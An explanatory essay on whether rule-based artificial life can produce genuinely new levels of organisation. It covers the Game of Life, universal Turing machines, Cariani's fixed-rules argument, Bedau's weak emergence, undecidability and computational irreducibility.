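# Can rule-based artificial life produce genuinely new levels of organisation?

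## What are rule-based artificial life, universal machines and levels?

Artificial life is the study of life by building things that behave like living things, mostly in computer programs but also in machines and test tubes. Christopher Langton, an American computer scientist, named the field and organised its first workshop, at Los Alamos in 1987. Langton points out in *Artificial Life* that all known organisms share a carbon chemistry and a common descent, so biologists can hardly tell which of their features any living thing must have and which are accidents of history on Earth. Because alien organisms are unlikely to turn up soon, he proposed making other examples of life to study. The subject would then be "life-as-it-could-be", which includes "life-as-we-know-it".

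Langton also wanted to reverse biology's usual direction of work. In his manifesto for the 1987 workshop, reprinted in his *A New Definition of Artificial Life*, he describes biologists as starting with the whole organism and working down through organs and cells to molecules. Artificial life starts at the bottom, with many simple objects that each follow a rule for responding to the others. The researcher runs them together, without a central controller, and watches what they do collectively.

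"Rule-based artificial life" means the software branch of artificial life, where a designer specifies the states each part can take, the rules by which parts change, and the starting arrangement. Most work in artificial life is software, but some uses physical devices. The philosopher Mark Bedau's survey chapter *Artificial Life* describes robots with evolved controllers and "evolvable hardware", in which a process modelled on natural selection reconfigures electronic circuits. A chemical branch tries to assemble cell-like systems from non-living molecules. Only the software is plainly a program. A robot usually carries a program, but its wheels and sensors also obey physics that no programmer wrote, and a flask of chemicals contains no program in the ordinary sense.

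### Turing machines and simulation

Any program of this sort can run, given enough time and memory, on one very simple kind of machine, which the British mathematician Alan Turing described in 1936. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, he devised his "automatic machines" to compute real numbers, and the logician Alonzo Church named them after him in a review.

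A Turing machine has an endless tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol, and a head that sits over one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of internal states. At each step the head reads the symbol under it, and a fixed table lists, for that symbol and the current state, which symbol to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. For example, a table with two entries can add one to a row of tally marks. If the head reads a mark, it moves right, and if it reads a blank, it writes a mark and the machine halts.

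Since the table is finite, anyone can write it on a tape as a string of symbols. Turing saw that a single machine could then imitate all the others. This universal Turing machine reads the description of another machine, looks up the entry that applies, carries it out on a copy of that machine's tape, and repeats. De Mol (2025), in *Notes to Turing Machines*, traces the logical design of the modern stored-program computer back to this treatment of a program as data. Langton calls such computers "second-order machines" because they have no behaviour of their own until someone gives them the specification of a particular machine to imitate.

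One system, the host, imitates, or simulates, another, the guest, if there is an encoding *E*, fixed beforehand, that turns each guest state *s* into a host state *E*(*s*), such that whenever the guest's rule takes *s* to *s′*, the host started in *E*(*s*) eventually reaches *E*(*s′*). The host may need a million steps for one step of the guest, and it may look nothing like the guest. The encoding must be computable by a machine, because otherwise the encoding itself could do the computation that the host is supposed to do. *A Particular Universal Cellular Automaton* (2009) gives a version of this condition for grid-based systems. A computable function turns each input of a Turing machine into a starting configuration and a pattern, and the pattern eventually appears in the run if and only if the machine halts on that input.

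### The Game of Life

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of a finite number of states. All the cells change at the same moment, each according to the same rule about its neighbours. The best known is the Game of Life, which the Cambridge mathematician John Conway devised and Martin Gardner (1970) introduced to the public in *The Game of Life, Part I*. Its grid is an endless checkerboard. Each square is alive or dead and has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. The full rule is as follows.

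- A dead square becomes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive.
- A live square stays alive if two or three of its neighbours are alive.
- Every other square is dead at the next tick.

Conway's instructions for playing the Game of Life by hand are a simple example of simulation. The rule requires all squares to change at once, but a person can only change one at a time. So the player marks every counter that is going to die, places counters of a second colour wherever a birth is due, checks the board, and only then removes the dead counters. An ordinary computer solves the same problem in much the same way, by keeping the old grid until it has finished the new one.

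Most small patterns soon die out, freeze or start to blink. Conway's group found one of five squares that does something else. Here it is over four ticks, with # for a live square and the frame held still:

```
tick 0    tick 1    tick 2    tick 3    tick 4
. # . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .   . . . .
. . # .   # . # .   . . # .   . # . .   . . # .
# # # .   . # # .   # . # .   . . # #   . . . #
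. . . .   . # . .   . # # .   . # # .   . # # #
```

On the first tick, the top square and the left-hand square of the bottom row die because each has only one live neighbour. The dead squares just above that left-hand square and just below the middle of the row each have three live neighbours, so they come alive. The other three live squares each have two or three live neighbours and survive. Every later tick also brings two deaths and two births. After two ticks the pattern is a mirror image of its original shape, slightly shifted. After four it has its original shape again, one square further down and one to the right. On an otherwise empty grid it repeats this cycle for ever.

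Conway named it the glider. It moves one square diagonally every four ticks, a quarter of what he called the speed of light, the limit of one square per tick on any influence in the grid. The squares themselves cannot move, and the glider does not keep its material, since each of the five original live squares has died at least once by tick 4. The rule covers only a square and its eight neighbours, and contains no term for gliders, motion or direction.

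### Gliders as signals

Conway conjectured that no finite pattern could grow without limit, and offered a prize for a proof or a counterexample. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology won it in November 1970, when its member William Gosper found a "gun", a pattern that returns to its starting shape every 30 ticks and releases a new glider each time. Gosper later found the "eater", a stable pattern of seven squares that destroys a glider on contact and then returns to its original shape.

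A builder can make logic gates from guns and eaters. *Implementation of Logical Functions in the Game of Life* uses a regular stream of gliders to carry binary digits, with the gliders' path serving as the wire. A glider stands for 1 and a gap for 0. When two well-timed streams cross at a right angle, gliders that meet destroy each other, while a glider that meets a gap flies on. Suppose an input stream *a* crosses the unbroken stream from a gun. Each glider in *a* destroys one of the gun's gliders and each gap lets one through, so the gun's stream leaves the crossing as NOT *a*.

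An AND gate uses two such crossings. The first turns *b* into NOT *b*. The second sends *a* across the NOT *b* stream, where a glider from *a* gets through only if it meets a gap, and the gaps are where *b* has gliders. The surviving stream is *a* AND *b*. *GOL in GOL in HOL* (2025) describes a gate based on this formula whose signals are lightweight spaceships, which are larger moving patterns, because one kind of collision destroys a glider and leaves the spaceship unharmed. Eaters absorb the unneeded streams.

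NOT and AND gates are enough to build any logical circuit. A computer also needs memory and a clock, and patterns in Life can supply both, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* explains. Conway and Gosper independently showed that these components can be combined into a Turing machine, which makes Life universal. LifeWiki's *Universal computer* lists machines that people have since built in Life, including a universal Turing machine that Paul Rendell completed in 2010, Nicolas Loizeau's 2016 8-bit programmable computer, made from four kinds of part, and a 32-bit processor from December 2024. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) distinguishes the ability to simulate any Turing machine from the ability to simulate any cellular automaton of the same dimension, and lists Life as having both.

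Conway described a Life pattern that would search for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. The pattern would try one set of numbers after another and fade away if it found a counterexample. Gardner used this example to explain why no general method can tell in advance whether a Life pattern will settle down. Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor completed a proof of the theorem in 1994, so mathematicians now know from that proof, rather than from studying Life's rules, that Conway's pattern would run for ever.

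A universal Turing machine and Life can each simulate the other, so any limit on what one can compute also applies to the other and to every other artificial life program.

### Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton

The idea of a computer inside a grid is older than Life. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked what kind of logical organisation would allow a machine to reproduce. He first pictured a machine floating on a pond among loose parts, able to build any machine from a description. Given a description of itself, it would build another machine like itself, but the offspring would have no description and so could not reproduce. Von Neumann therefore added a device that copies the description and attaches the copy to the offspring. The machine uses the description both as instructions to follow and as data to copy. Biologists discovered some years later that living cells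 use DNA in both ways.

Von Neumann's colleague Stanislaw Ulam suggested replacing the pond with a grid, which led von Neumann to the first cellular automaton. Its cells had 29 possible states and four neighbours each, and the self-reproducing pattern took up about 200,000 cells. The pattern was so large because von Neumann wanted it to contain a universal computer and build whatever its description specified. Copying alone is too easy to prove much. Gardner describes a rule of Edward Fredkin's under which every pattern turns into four replicas of itself. Arthur Burks finished von Neumann's work after his death in 1957, and in 1995 Renato Nobili and Umberto Pesavento published a complete implementation, using a variant with 32 states. Their pattern needs about 63 billion steps to copy itself.

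Von Neumann acknowledged that by starting from ready-made parts "one has thrown half of the problem out the window", and perhaps the more important half, since the model doesn't explain how such parts could arise from real particles. Langton replied that this leaves out the interesting part if we ask how life came out of chemistry, but not if we ask how lifelike behaviour can come out of simple interacting elements.

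### Levels

A level is a class of structures that consist of lower-level parts and have properties or regularities that those parts lack. For example, cells are made of molecules, and a cell divides in two, with a full set of genes for each half, which none of its molecules does. Organisms are made of cells, and an animal hunts although its cells do not. In *Weak Emergence*, Bedau (1997) also includes organs and ecosystems in this series, and observes that behaviour at each level seems autonomous with respect to the level below.

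The microstate of a system is the complete state of all its parts at one moment. In Life it is the list of which squares are alive, and a patch of ten squares by ten has 2¹⁰⁰ possible microstates, a number with 31 digits. A macrostate is a coarser description worked out from the microstate, such as how many squares are alive, or whether a glider is crossing the patch. Many different microstates share the same macrostate. Not every macrostate corresponds to a level, and the number of live squares, for example, doesn't identify any structure. Gliders are a better candidate for a level, since they have a heading and a speed, and their collisions have regular results. Guns and logic gates stand above gliders in roughly the way that gliders stand above squares.

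The definition alone is easy to satisfy, though. In his survey chapter, Bedau gives the example of a circle, which has a shape although its points have none. Anyone who knows that all the points are the same distance from a centre already knows that they form a circle, so the shape is no surprise. The question about artificial life is whether a program with fixed rules can, just by running, produce a level of organisation that is new in some stronger sense. Peter Cariani and others answer no, arguing that the rules and the starting state determine everything in advance. Bedau defends a middle ground he calls weak emergence, which consists of macrostates that can be derived only by simulation. Other researchers look for the answer in experiments such as Tierra, in which self-copying pieces of code evolve in a computer's memory.

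Whether a simulated organism would be alive is a separate question. Olson (1997), in *The Ontological Basis of Strong Artificial Life*, asks whether such an organism could be a pattern of information, an electrical process or a piece of the hardware, and finds difficulties with every answer. The question of levels doesn't depend on the answer. Hardly anyone would call a glider alive, but it has a speed and a heading that no square on the board has.

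## Why would a program be unable to produce anything new?

Peter Cariani began to work out his case against purely computational novelty as a doctoral student at the State University of New York at Binghamton. His dissertation, *On the Design of Devices with Emergent Semantic Functions* (1989), is about how symbols acquire new functions in organisms, scientific models and machines that learn. He brought the case to artificial life in *Emergence and Artificial Life* (1991), a paper in the proceedings of the field's second workshop. There he took up the puzzle of how a designer could build a device that does more than the designer specified, which he called Descartes' dictum. He later set out the argument at length in a chapter of *Computers and Creativity*, edited by McCormack and d'Inverno (2012).

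According to the fixed-rules argument, a program's rules and starting state determine everything it can produce, so nothing in its run is genuinely new. Cariani's main contribution is an account of what "genuinely new" would require.

### New arrangements and new primitives

For Cariani, a primitive is a basic element whose parts, if it has any, play no role in the system. Letters are the primitives of written words. A printed A is made of three strokes, but they have no further role once a reader has recognised the letter. The primitives of a digital computer are its states, and those of the Game of Life are the live square and the dead square.

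A sentence that nobody has written before puts existing letters in a new order, which is combinatoric novelty. Creative novelty requires a new primitive, such as an extra letter in the alphabet, and writing longer sentences never adds one. Cariani sees the same difference in evolution, between reshuffling existing genes and producing entirely new ones, or between refining an old sense and gaining a new one. People cannot perceive X-rays however they combine sight, hearing and touch. Cariani (1998) points out that machines that learn to sort things have the same problem, because if the designer leaves out a feature that the task requires, no amount of computation on the other features will supply it.

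What counts as a primitive depends on how the system is described, and Cariani calls such a description a frame. If the primitives are Roman letters, the Greek letters alpha and lambda are new, because no string of Roman letters yields them. They are only combinations of existing primitives if the frame starts from lines and curves. Cariani accepts that an observer may often be able to find a lower-level frame in which the novelty disappears, but he argues that an observer who moves to that frame has changed the definition of the system.

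### The argument premise by premise

Cariani does not number his premises, but his claims and those of later writers fit together like this:

1. The designer of a program supplies a stock of primitives, a set of rules and a starting state.
2. The rules and the present microstate settle the next microstate or, if the program draws random numbers, settle which microstates can come next and how likely each one is.
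3. Every microstate in the run is therefore an arrangement of primitives that the designer supplied.
4. An observer works out every macrostate, such as "a glider is crossing the grid", from the microstate, so the macrostate adds nothing to what the microstate already contains.
5. A genuinely new level of organisation requires new primitives, because a new arrangement of old ones is only combinatoric novelty.

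It follows that no program can produce a genuinely new level of organisation.

The argument applies to every program because a single universal Turing machine can run them all. A cleverer rule does not avoid it, since any rule can be reduced to a finite table for handling a finite set of symbols, and running the machine never adds a symbol to that set.

Cariani avoids machines with endless tapes because nobody can build one. He counts a physical process as a computation only if an observer can match its observable states, and the steps between them, one to one with those of a specified deterministic finite-state automaton, a machine with a finite number of states, each of which has exactly one successor for a given input. Digital computers meet this definition, and so do the planets, since people can use their positions for reliable calculation. Running a program cannot increase the number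 of states that the hardware allows, so somebody has to wire in more memory to get more states. Rocha's *Artificial Semantically Closed Objects* starts instead from the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine can carry out any procedure that a person could follow mechanically. This definition of computation is broader, since a Turing machine's tape has no end.

Cariani's definition excludes much of what people ordinarily call computing. Suppose a machine is calculating the thousandth digit of π and, halfway through, the result comes to depend on the temperature of the room. Two runs will then rarely agree, and Cariani no longer counts the process as a pure computation. His claim excludes programs that respond to a camera or a user's typing for the same reason. It does cover the Game of Life and similar programs, because they take no input once they have started.

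### Entailment and random numbers

Groß and McMullin (2002) state the second and fourth premises most clearly, in *The Creation of Novelty in Artificial Chemistries*. They consider models made up of many "agents", each a package of variables with some programmed behaviours. Life is a simple case, in which every square is an agent that never moves. In all such models the present microstate determines the next one, and in that sense, they write, the microstate contains everything there is to know about the state of the model.

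Groß and McMullin then ask what could count as new in such a model. Reaching a microstate for the first time is too easy to be enough. They imagine a program that starts with a single agent whose only behaviour is to make more agents like itself. The population grows exponentially, every microstate is new, and even the number of variables needed to describe the model keeps rising, yet nobody would call the program creative. They conclude that interesting novelty must lie at the level of macrostates, if it exists at all. Whether a macrostate is new then depends as much on the rule the observer uses to derive it as on the underlying microstate.

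If the trouble is that each state determines the next, adding randomness should remove it. Groß and McMullin first consider a program that picks every microstate completely at random. Each state is unpredictable, but the run has no regularities to find, and they exclude this case as trivial. That leaves programs that mix fixed rules with some randomness, as most simulations of evolution do.

Groß and McMullin take their evidence on this point from Tierra, a system of self-copying programs built by the biologist Thomas Ray. Random changes to the programs' code drive evolution in Tierra, and a researcher can vary these changes by giving the random-number generator a different starting value, called a seed. Runs with different seeds look much alike. When they start from the same ancestor program, parasites, which exploit other programs, essentially always emerge, and so do hyperparasites, which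 exploit the parasites. Groß and McMullin argue that if chance were the source of the novelty, a different seed should nearly always lead to something of a different kind. Borrowing the philosopher Karl Popper's phrase "indeterminism is not enough", they infer that the fixed rules already contain a set of attractors, meaning patterns of behaviour that runs settle into, and that chance only moves the system from one attractor to another.

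The inference is reasonable but weaker than it looks. "Parasites emerged" is a coarse macrostate, and two runs that share it may differ in almost everything else. By Groß and McMullin's own account, whether two runs count as the same depends partly on the description used to compare them.

Ordinary programs use pseudo-random numbers, which a fixed formula generates from a seed. If the seed counts as part of the starting state, the run is deterministic, and reusing the seed reproduces it. Even true randomness would not affect the third premise. If a program flipped a coin for every square of a Life grid at every tick, each square would still be either alive or dead.

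### How an observer can recognise a new primitive

Cariani based his test for whether a new primitive has appeared on the work of the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who defined emergence as a departure of a material system's behaviour from what a model of the system predicts. Soler-Adillon explains in *The Open, the Closed and the Emergent* that the observer must first commit to a model by defining the system's states and the transitions between them, then predict what will happen next, and can report emergence only when something unanticipated happens. Cariani calls this emergence relative to a model.

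Whether a failed prediction is evidence of something new depends on how the observer has to repair the model. Suppose an observer is watching a small robot that has a light sensor and a touch sensor, each either on or off, and that can turn left or right. The model is a table with four rows, one for each combination of readings, and each row gives a turn. If training changes the robot's response to light, some predictions fail, but the observer can correct them by changing entries in the same four rows. Cariani classes this as combinatoric.

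Suppose the robot becomes sensitive to sound. With the light on and nothing touching it, it sometimes turns left and sometimes right, and rewriting the four rows can't make the predictions reliable. This is creative novelty, because the observer has to start recording sound as well, which doubles the table to eight rows. Cariani (1997), in *L'émergence de nouveaux signaux primitifs dans les systèmes neuronaux*, counts each new independent observable as one more dimension of the model, so the robot's model has gone from two dimensions to three. A system that only recombines its primitives never requires the observer to add a dimension.

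Life fails the test, because an observer who records every square and knows Conway's rule will never make a wrong prediction, and so will never need another observable. Gliders, guns and the computers built from them are all combinatoric novelty. Groß and McMullin's self-copying agent also fails if the observer looks for new categories rather than counting variables. Describing the agent takes ever more variables, but a model that includes the copying rule already has a category for every one of them.

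Soler-Adillon, who studies videogames, uses a related distinction to object to how game scholars use the word "emergent". They have applied it to *Pong* because its simple rules allow matches of every sort, from a quick rout to a long, dramatic finish. Soler-Adillon argues that this variety makes a game open, which is different from producing something new.

### What if the observer cannot see everything?

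In a 2009 summary of his argument, Cariani wrote that pure computation cannot make new primitives on its own "absent states or processes that are hidden from the observer". The verdict on Life assumed an observer who could see the whole grid.

Suppose instead that the observer sees only a small window containing a blinker, three live squares in a row that switch between horizontal and vertical at every tick. The observer's model has two alternating states and predicts the window perfectly at first. But a glider is heading for the blinker from a thousand squares away along the diagonal, outside the window. It moves one square every four ticks, so the model fails after about 4,000 ticks. To predict the window from then on, the observer has to start recording squares outside it. By the dimension test, a pure computation has produced creative novelty.

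Cariani has a possible answer to such cases. He remarks that a car engine that breaks down also violates its owner's predictions, but he is interested only in deviations that come from a system building new functions for itself. That would rule out the stray glider, but the dimension test would no longer be enough by itself, because someone must also judge whether the change is a new function. A program in which mutation and selection produced a new behaviour, out of the observer's sight, could pass both tests.

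Cariani counts a process as a computation only when an observer can match all its observable states and transitions to those of a specified automaton. If a hidden process breaks the match, then for that observer the observed process was never a pure computation, or has stopped being one. The claim that pure computation cannot create new primitives is therefore close to true by definition, because the observer's categories already cover every observable state and transition of a pure computation.

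The argument therefore doesn't show that organisms can do what programs can't. Anyone with the right tools can read every bit of a computer's memory, so a program can always have an observer who sees everything, and for that observer it never does anything creative. An organism has no such observer, and it surprises the people watching it because they know only a little of what goes on inside it. Cariani would have to compare the two under observers with equal access, which he doesn't claim to have done. He describes his aims as pragmatic, leaves the philosophical status of novelty to others, and sees no conflict between his account and explaining organisms by physical causes. He writes that novelty is due partly to changes in the system and partly to the observer's incomplete model.

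Abrahão and Zenil (2021) state the general difficulty in *Emergence and Algorithmic Information Dynamics of Systems and Observers*. A phenomenon can look reducible to one observer and emergent to another because of what each knows beforehand. They therefore treat observation as an interaction between two systems that disturb each other, which makes the observer part of the mathematics.

In practice, designers who want a machine that surprises even people with full access to its program still have to connect the program to something that isn't a program. Cariani favours letting a device build its own sensors.

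### Three ways for rules to fix the outcome

People who say that a program's rules "fix" what can arise may mean that the rules determine each step, that they define the possible states, or that they let someone predict the result. The fixed-rules argument is much more persuasive when these separate claims are treated as one.

The second premise is that a program's rule and current state determine its next state. Conway's rule gives each Life grid exactly one next grid, whether the grid is finite or infinite. Every standard Turing machine is deterministic in the same way.

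Delimitation, the third premise, can be quantified on a finite grid. The ten-by-ten patch of Life has 2¹⁰⁰ microstates, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰. Suppose its left edge is joined to its right and its top to its bottom, so that a glider leaving on one side comes back on the other. Every run must then end in a cycle, because the grid must repeat a microstate within 2¹⁰⁰ ticks, and the rule always gives the same microstate the same successor. A grid that freezes is in a cycle of length one. A single glider returns to its starting position after 40 ticks, having passed through only 40 of the 2¹⁰⁰ microstates.

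The number is an upper limit that no run can reach. The empty grid stays empty, and each of the 100 grids with one live square becomes empty, since a lone square dies. These 101 microstates have the same successor, so at least 100 microstates have no predecessor and can occur only as starting states.

A run on this grid must therefore eventually stop producing even the simplest kind of novelty, a microstate it hasn't been in before. That may take a long time, since a computer running a billion ticks a second would need about 40 trillion years to complete 2¹⁰⁰ ticks. Cariani's remark about memory is also easy to check on this grid. Adding one row and one column gives a grid of 121 squares with about two million times as many microstates, and nothing that happens on the smaller grid can cause that expansion.

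An endless grid is different. Gosper's gun never stops sending out gliders, so the pattern keeps growing and no microstate ever comes back. The supply of microstates is infinite, and yet somebody could list them all, as long as each has only finitely many live squares. Begin with the patterns that fit in a single square, of which there are two, counting the empty one. Go on to those that fit in a three-by-three block around it, which brings the total to 2⁹ = 512, then to those that fit in a five-by-five block, which brings it to 2²⁵ = 33,554,432, and so on outwards. Every finite pattern fits into some block, so every one has a place in the list. The glider is among the first 512. A run that starts with finitely many live squares always has finitely many, because nothing can spread faster than one square per tick, so no run ever leaves the list. (Patterns with infinitely many live squares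 cannot all go into one list, but no program could write even one of them out square by square.)

Every state in the run was on the list of possible microstates from the start, but being on that list is a very weak condition. The 2¹⁰⁰ microstates of the small grid include a rough drawing of every letter of every alphabet. If a person fills in squares on a ten-by-ten sheet of paper and designs a letter that nobody has seen before, that drawing was on the list too. The list excludes an eleventh row, a third state for a square, and colour. It does not rule out new letters or new levels of organisation, unless one has already decided to count only the squares as primitives.

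The limit applies to what the parts of a simulated world can do to one another. Groß and McMullin distinguish "closed" agents, which have a few behaviours that the programmer wrote in advance, from "open" agents, which carry a general-purpose computer and a program that mutation can alter. Tierra's inhabitants are open, and their behaviour varies far more than a designer could plan, but the world around them is closed. Groß and McMullin imagine adding predators to such a world. The prey might evolve all sorts of tricks, but they could never bury themselves in sand, because the world contains no sand and no process that could make any. A designer could add sand by hand, but that would only postpone the limit. Groß and McMullin credit Cariani's 1991 paper with the underlying point, and compare these creatures to organisms with programmable nervous systems inside bodies whose sensors and limbs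 can never change. Adams, Jacopin and colleagues (2024) reach a similar assessment two decades later. They write that biology seems to go on producing both new states and new rules, while artificial life has found mechanisms for new states but has had less success with new rules.

The third claim, that a program's author can foresee what it will do, does not follow from the other two. Conway wrote the rule that determined what Gosper's gun would do, yet he wrongly guessed that no pattern could grow without limit. The fate of his Fermat pattern was already settled when he described it, but nobody knew it until 1994. No general method can predict how every Life pattern will turn out, so there will always be runs that can surprise the person who wrote the rules, even though each run is determined and its possible states are known.

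People can also foresee outcomes that aren't determined. Someone who shakes a box of a million coins can't say how any one coin will land, but can safely predict that about half will be heads. Tierra is a milder case, since an experienced user can expect parasites without knowing which mutation will produce them.

The premises of Cariani and of Groß and McMullin concern what determines and limits a program's behaviour. None of them claims that designers can foresee everything their programs do. Yet the feeling that a program "only does what its designer put in" comes largely from assuming such foresight.

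### Which premise each reply attacks

The replies to the fixed-rules argument reject different premises, and some of them reject none.

| What the argument relies on | Who disputes it, and how |
|---|---|
| A fixed stock of separate states | Defenders of continuous dynamical systems hold that the state of a living thing varies smoothly and has no finite list of possible values. |
| Rules that settle each next step | Hardly anyone disputes this for programs. Adding random numbers weakens it without helping. |
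| Every microstate is an arrangement of what the designer supplied | Builders of evolving programs mostly accept this, and reply that arrangements which are themselves programs can do things that no designer put in. |
| Macrostates add nothing to microstates | Builders of artificial chemistries point to simulated molecules and larger structures with regularities that the single particles lack. |
| A new level needs new primitives | Bedau holds that a macrostate which only simulation can derive is emergent enough. |

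Bedau calls weak emergence an "innocent" form of emergence, and his reply concedes the most. He can accept that the rules determine every step and delimit every state, and still argue that we cannot foresee the results. Boschetti and Symons claim more in *Novel Properties Generated by Interacting Computational Systems*. They define novelty and causality for computational systems and describe a simple system of interacting parts that produces genuine novelty under those definitions. They also set out what it would mean for its emergent properties to have causal powers. If they are right, the argument's conclusion is false even for pure computation, so their dispute with Cariani depends on whose definition of novelty is better.

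People who build devices that grow their own sensors can accept the whole argument, because it applies only to programs and their devices are more than programs. One objection disputes none of the premises but points out that nature has fixed laws too, so the same reasoning might prove that nothing new has ever happened anywhere.

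## What does mathematics say about the output of a fixed program?

Two kinds of theorems about computation are relevant to the fixed-rules argument. Some show that no general method can predict what every program will do, even given its complete rules and starting state. Others set an upper limit on how complex a program's output can become, which makes precise the suspicion that a program returns only what its designer put in.

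### The halting problem

Some programs halt, and others run for ever. The halting problem is to decide which will happen, for every program and every input. Turing's work of 1936 implies that no program can do this.

Suppose someone has written such a program and called it H. Given a program *p* and an input *x*, H always finishes and correctly answers "halts" or "runs for ever". Since a program is a string of symbols, it can also serve as an input, even to itself. Now write a second program, D, which takes a program *p* and works like this:

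1. D uses H to find out whether *p* halts when its input is its own text.
2. If the answer is "halts", D goes into an endless loop.
3. If the answer is "runs for ever", D halts.

When D is given its own text as input, it loops for ever if H outputs "halts", and it halts if H outputs "runs for ever". H is wrong in both cases, so no such program can exist.

Mathematicians call a family of yes-or-no questions undecidable if no single method answers all of them correctly and always finishes. They can still work out what a particular program will eventually do, as they did for Conway's Fermat pattern.

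### Undecidable questions in the Game of Life

Because Life patterns can act as Turing machines, the halting problem applies to them too. In particular, no general method can decide whether a Life pattern fades, meaning that it ends with every square dead. *Growth and Decay in Life-Like Cellular Automata* (2009) explains that the proof depends on turning a Turing machine into a Life pattern that destroys itself completely when the machine halts and keeps some squares alive as long as it runs. Anyone who could always tell whether such a pattern fades could solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

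Whether a pattern ever settles down is also undecidable. Adding a step counter to the machine keeps it from repeating a state while it runs, so the pattern settles if and only if the machine halts. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* proves that if a cellular automaton simulates a system that simulates Turing machines, then the automaton simulates Turing machines too. Undecidability therefore extends to any rule that can be connected to a universal machine through a chain of simulations, however long. Some continuous systems also have undecidable questions.

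If a pattern dies out, an observer who keeps watching will eventually see it happen, but if it doesn't, watching alone can never prove that. Wolfram Science shows four starting patterns under one simple rule for cells of four colours. One dies out after 36 steps and another after 1,017, while the outcome of the other two is still unclear after a million steps.

A finite grid removes the undecidability, because every run must eventually repeat a microstate. According to *Playing Games with Algorithms*, a survey of the difficulty of puzzles and games, deciding whether a Life population dies out in a bounded region is "PSPACE-complete", meaning it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. For the ten-by-ten grid, a computer needs only 100 bits to store the current grid and about 100 more to count ticks, but the count might reach 2¹⁰⁰.

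Mathematicians can still prove that Life can never do certain things. Salo and Törmä (2022), in *What can oracles teach us about the ultimate fate of life?*, proved that for every number *n* there is a configuration that can appear at tick *n* but at no later tick. They also found a stable pattern containing a finite piece whose only possible predecessor is itself. That piece can be on a grid only if it was there from the start, so no collision of gliders can build it.

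Gan, Li and Zhu (2026), in *The Ultimate Fate of Life Is Not Shared*, constructed a finite pattern that can occur at arbitrarily late ticks, as can the same pattern rotated by 90 degrees. But no configuration that can appear arbitrarily late contains both, at any distance from each other. Their proof works backwards in time. The first pattern forces earlier grids to have contained a vertical stripe, longer the further back one goes, and the rotated copy forces a horizontal one. Far enough back, the stripes cross and require different values for the same square. A starting grid can contain both patterns, but for any given distance between them there is a tick after which no grid can contain them that close together.

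Defenders of novelty in programs, such as Bedau, cite undecidability, but it only shows that a program's author can't foresee everything the program does. The state after any given number of ticks is always computable.

### Computational irreducibility

The physicist Stephen Wolfram proposed in 1985 that some systems are computationally irreducible, meaning there is no quicker way to find their state after *n* steps than to go through the steps. Unlike undecidability, computational irreducibility concerns how long it takes to find an answer that can always be found.

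The simplest examples are rows of cells, each black or white, in which a cell's next colour depends on itself and its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colourings, so a rule is a list of eight outcomes, and there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Wolfram numbered them by reading the eight outcomes as a binary number. Rule 254 turns a cell black if any of the three is black. Starting from one black cell, it gives a solid bar of 2*n* + 1 black cells after *n* steps, so we can predict the result without running the rule. Rule 90 turns a cell black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black. Its patterns look intricate, but a little algebra shows that after 1,024 steps from one black cell, exactly two cells are black, each 1,024 cells from the starting point.

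Nobody has found such shortcuts for Rule 30 or Rule 110. Langton's ant moves over a grid of white and black squares, turning left on white and right on black, and reversing each square's colour before moving on. Starting on an all-white grid, it wanders in apparent disorder for about 10,000 steps and then builds a straight road by repeating a cycle of 104 steps. From then on, a person can work out its position with simple arithmetic, so irreducibility looks more like a property of stretches of a run than of a rule. Similarly, in Life, a person can calculate that Gosper's gun will have sent out about 33 million gliders after a billion ticks without running it that long.

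Zwirn (2023), in *Explaining Emergence*, points out that Wolfram's first definition is too fragile, because a program can avoid computing the actual intermediate states without saving any work. It could compute the negative of every state, with black and white swapped, and reverse only the last one. Even when a program does save work, the saving may be small. For example, a program can run any of the 256 rules two steps at a time by using a table of what each block of five cells becomes after two steps.

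Zwirn's definition allows for such cases. He treats the state after *n* steps as a function *f*(*n*), which is irreducible if every machine that computes it has to pass through approximations of all the earlier values. An approximation counts only if it can be turned into the true value in about the average time that the fastest machine writing out *f*(1), *f*(2) and so on in order spends on one value. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, proved that if a system is irreducible in this sense, no computation of its *n*th state can be faster than simulating it step by step.

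The theorem doesn't identify which systems are irreducible. Zwirn wrote in 2023 that Rule 110 and Langton's ant were only candidates, and that proving the existence of even one irreducible function was an open problem. His *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) reports work suggesting that irreducibility depends on how a problem is represented.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) makes the stronger claim that computing a cell far into a run of Rule 110 requires simulating each step in sequence. The argument is that the rule is universal and that many prediction problems for cellular automata are "P-complete". If a widely held assumption in complexity theory is correct, even huge numbers of processors working in parallel cannot dramatically speed up P-complete problems. That is good evidence against large shortcuts, but it doesn't show that a program must go through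 every step, and the two-step table is a counterexample to the literal claim.

A weaker statement does have a proof. No method can take any program and any number *t* and always work out, in far fewer than *t* steps, whether the program halts within *t* steps. If one existed, D could apply it to itself, get the answer early and do the opposite before *t* steps had passed. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns made this kind of argument precise in 1965, in what is now called the time hierarchy theorem. This rules out a shortcut that works for all programs, and so also one that works for all patterns in a system that simulates programs efficiently, such as Life. A particular pattern may still have a shortcut, and for most interesting patterns irreducibility remains a conjecture.

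Critics reply that people rarely want the complete microstate. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) calls Wolfram's message misleading and gives the example of the air in a room, where the molecules move chaotically but pressure, volume and temperature obey a simple law. On this view, irreducibility reflects a failure to find the right variables. Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld had already worked out this idea in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, where they replaced blocks of cells with single larger cells that follow their own rule.

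One case, Rule 146, is easy to check by hand. It turns a cell black if all three cells are black, or if the cell is white and exactly one neighbour is black. From a random start, the pattern looks disordered. If we divide the row into groups of three, call a group full when all its cells are black, and look only at every third step, then a group is full exactly when it and both neighbouring groups were full at the previous look. This is easy to predict, because every run of full groups shrinks from both ends. But the description ignores nearly everything that Rule 146 does, and from a random start there are soon no full groups left.

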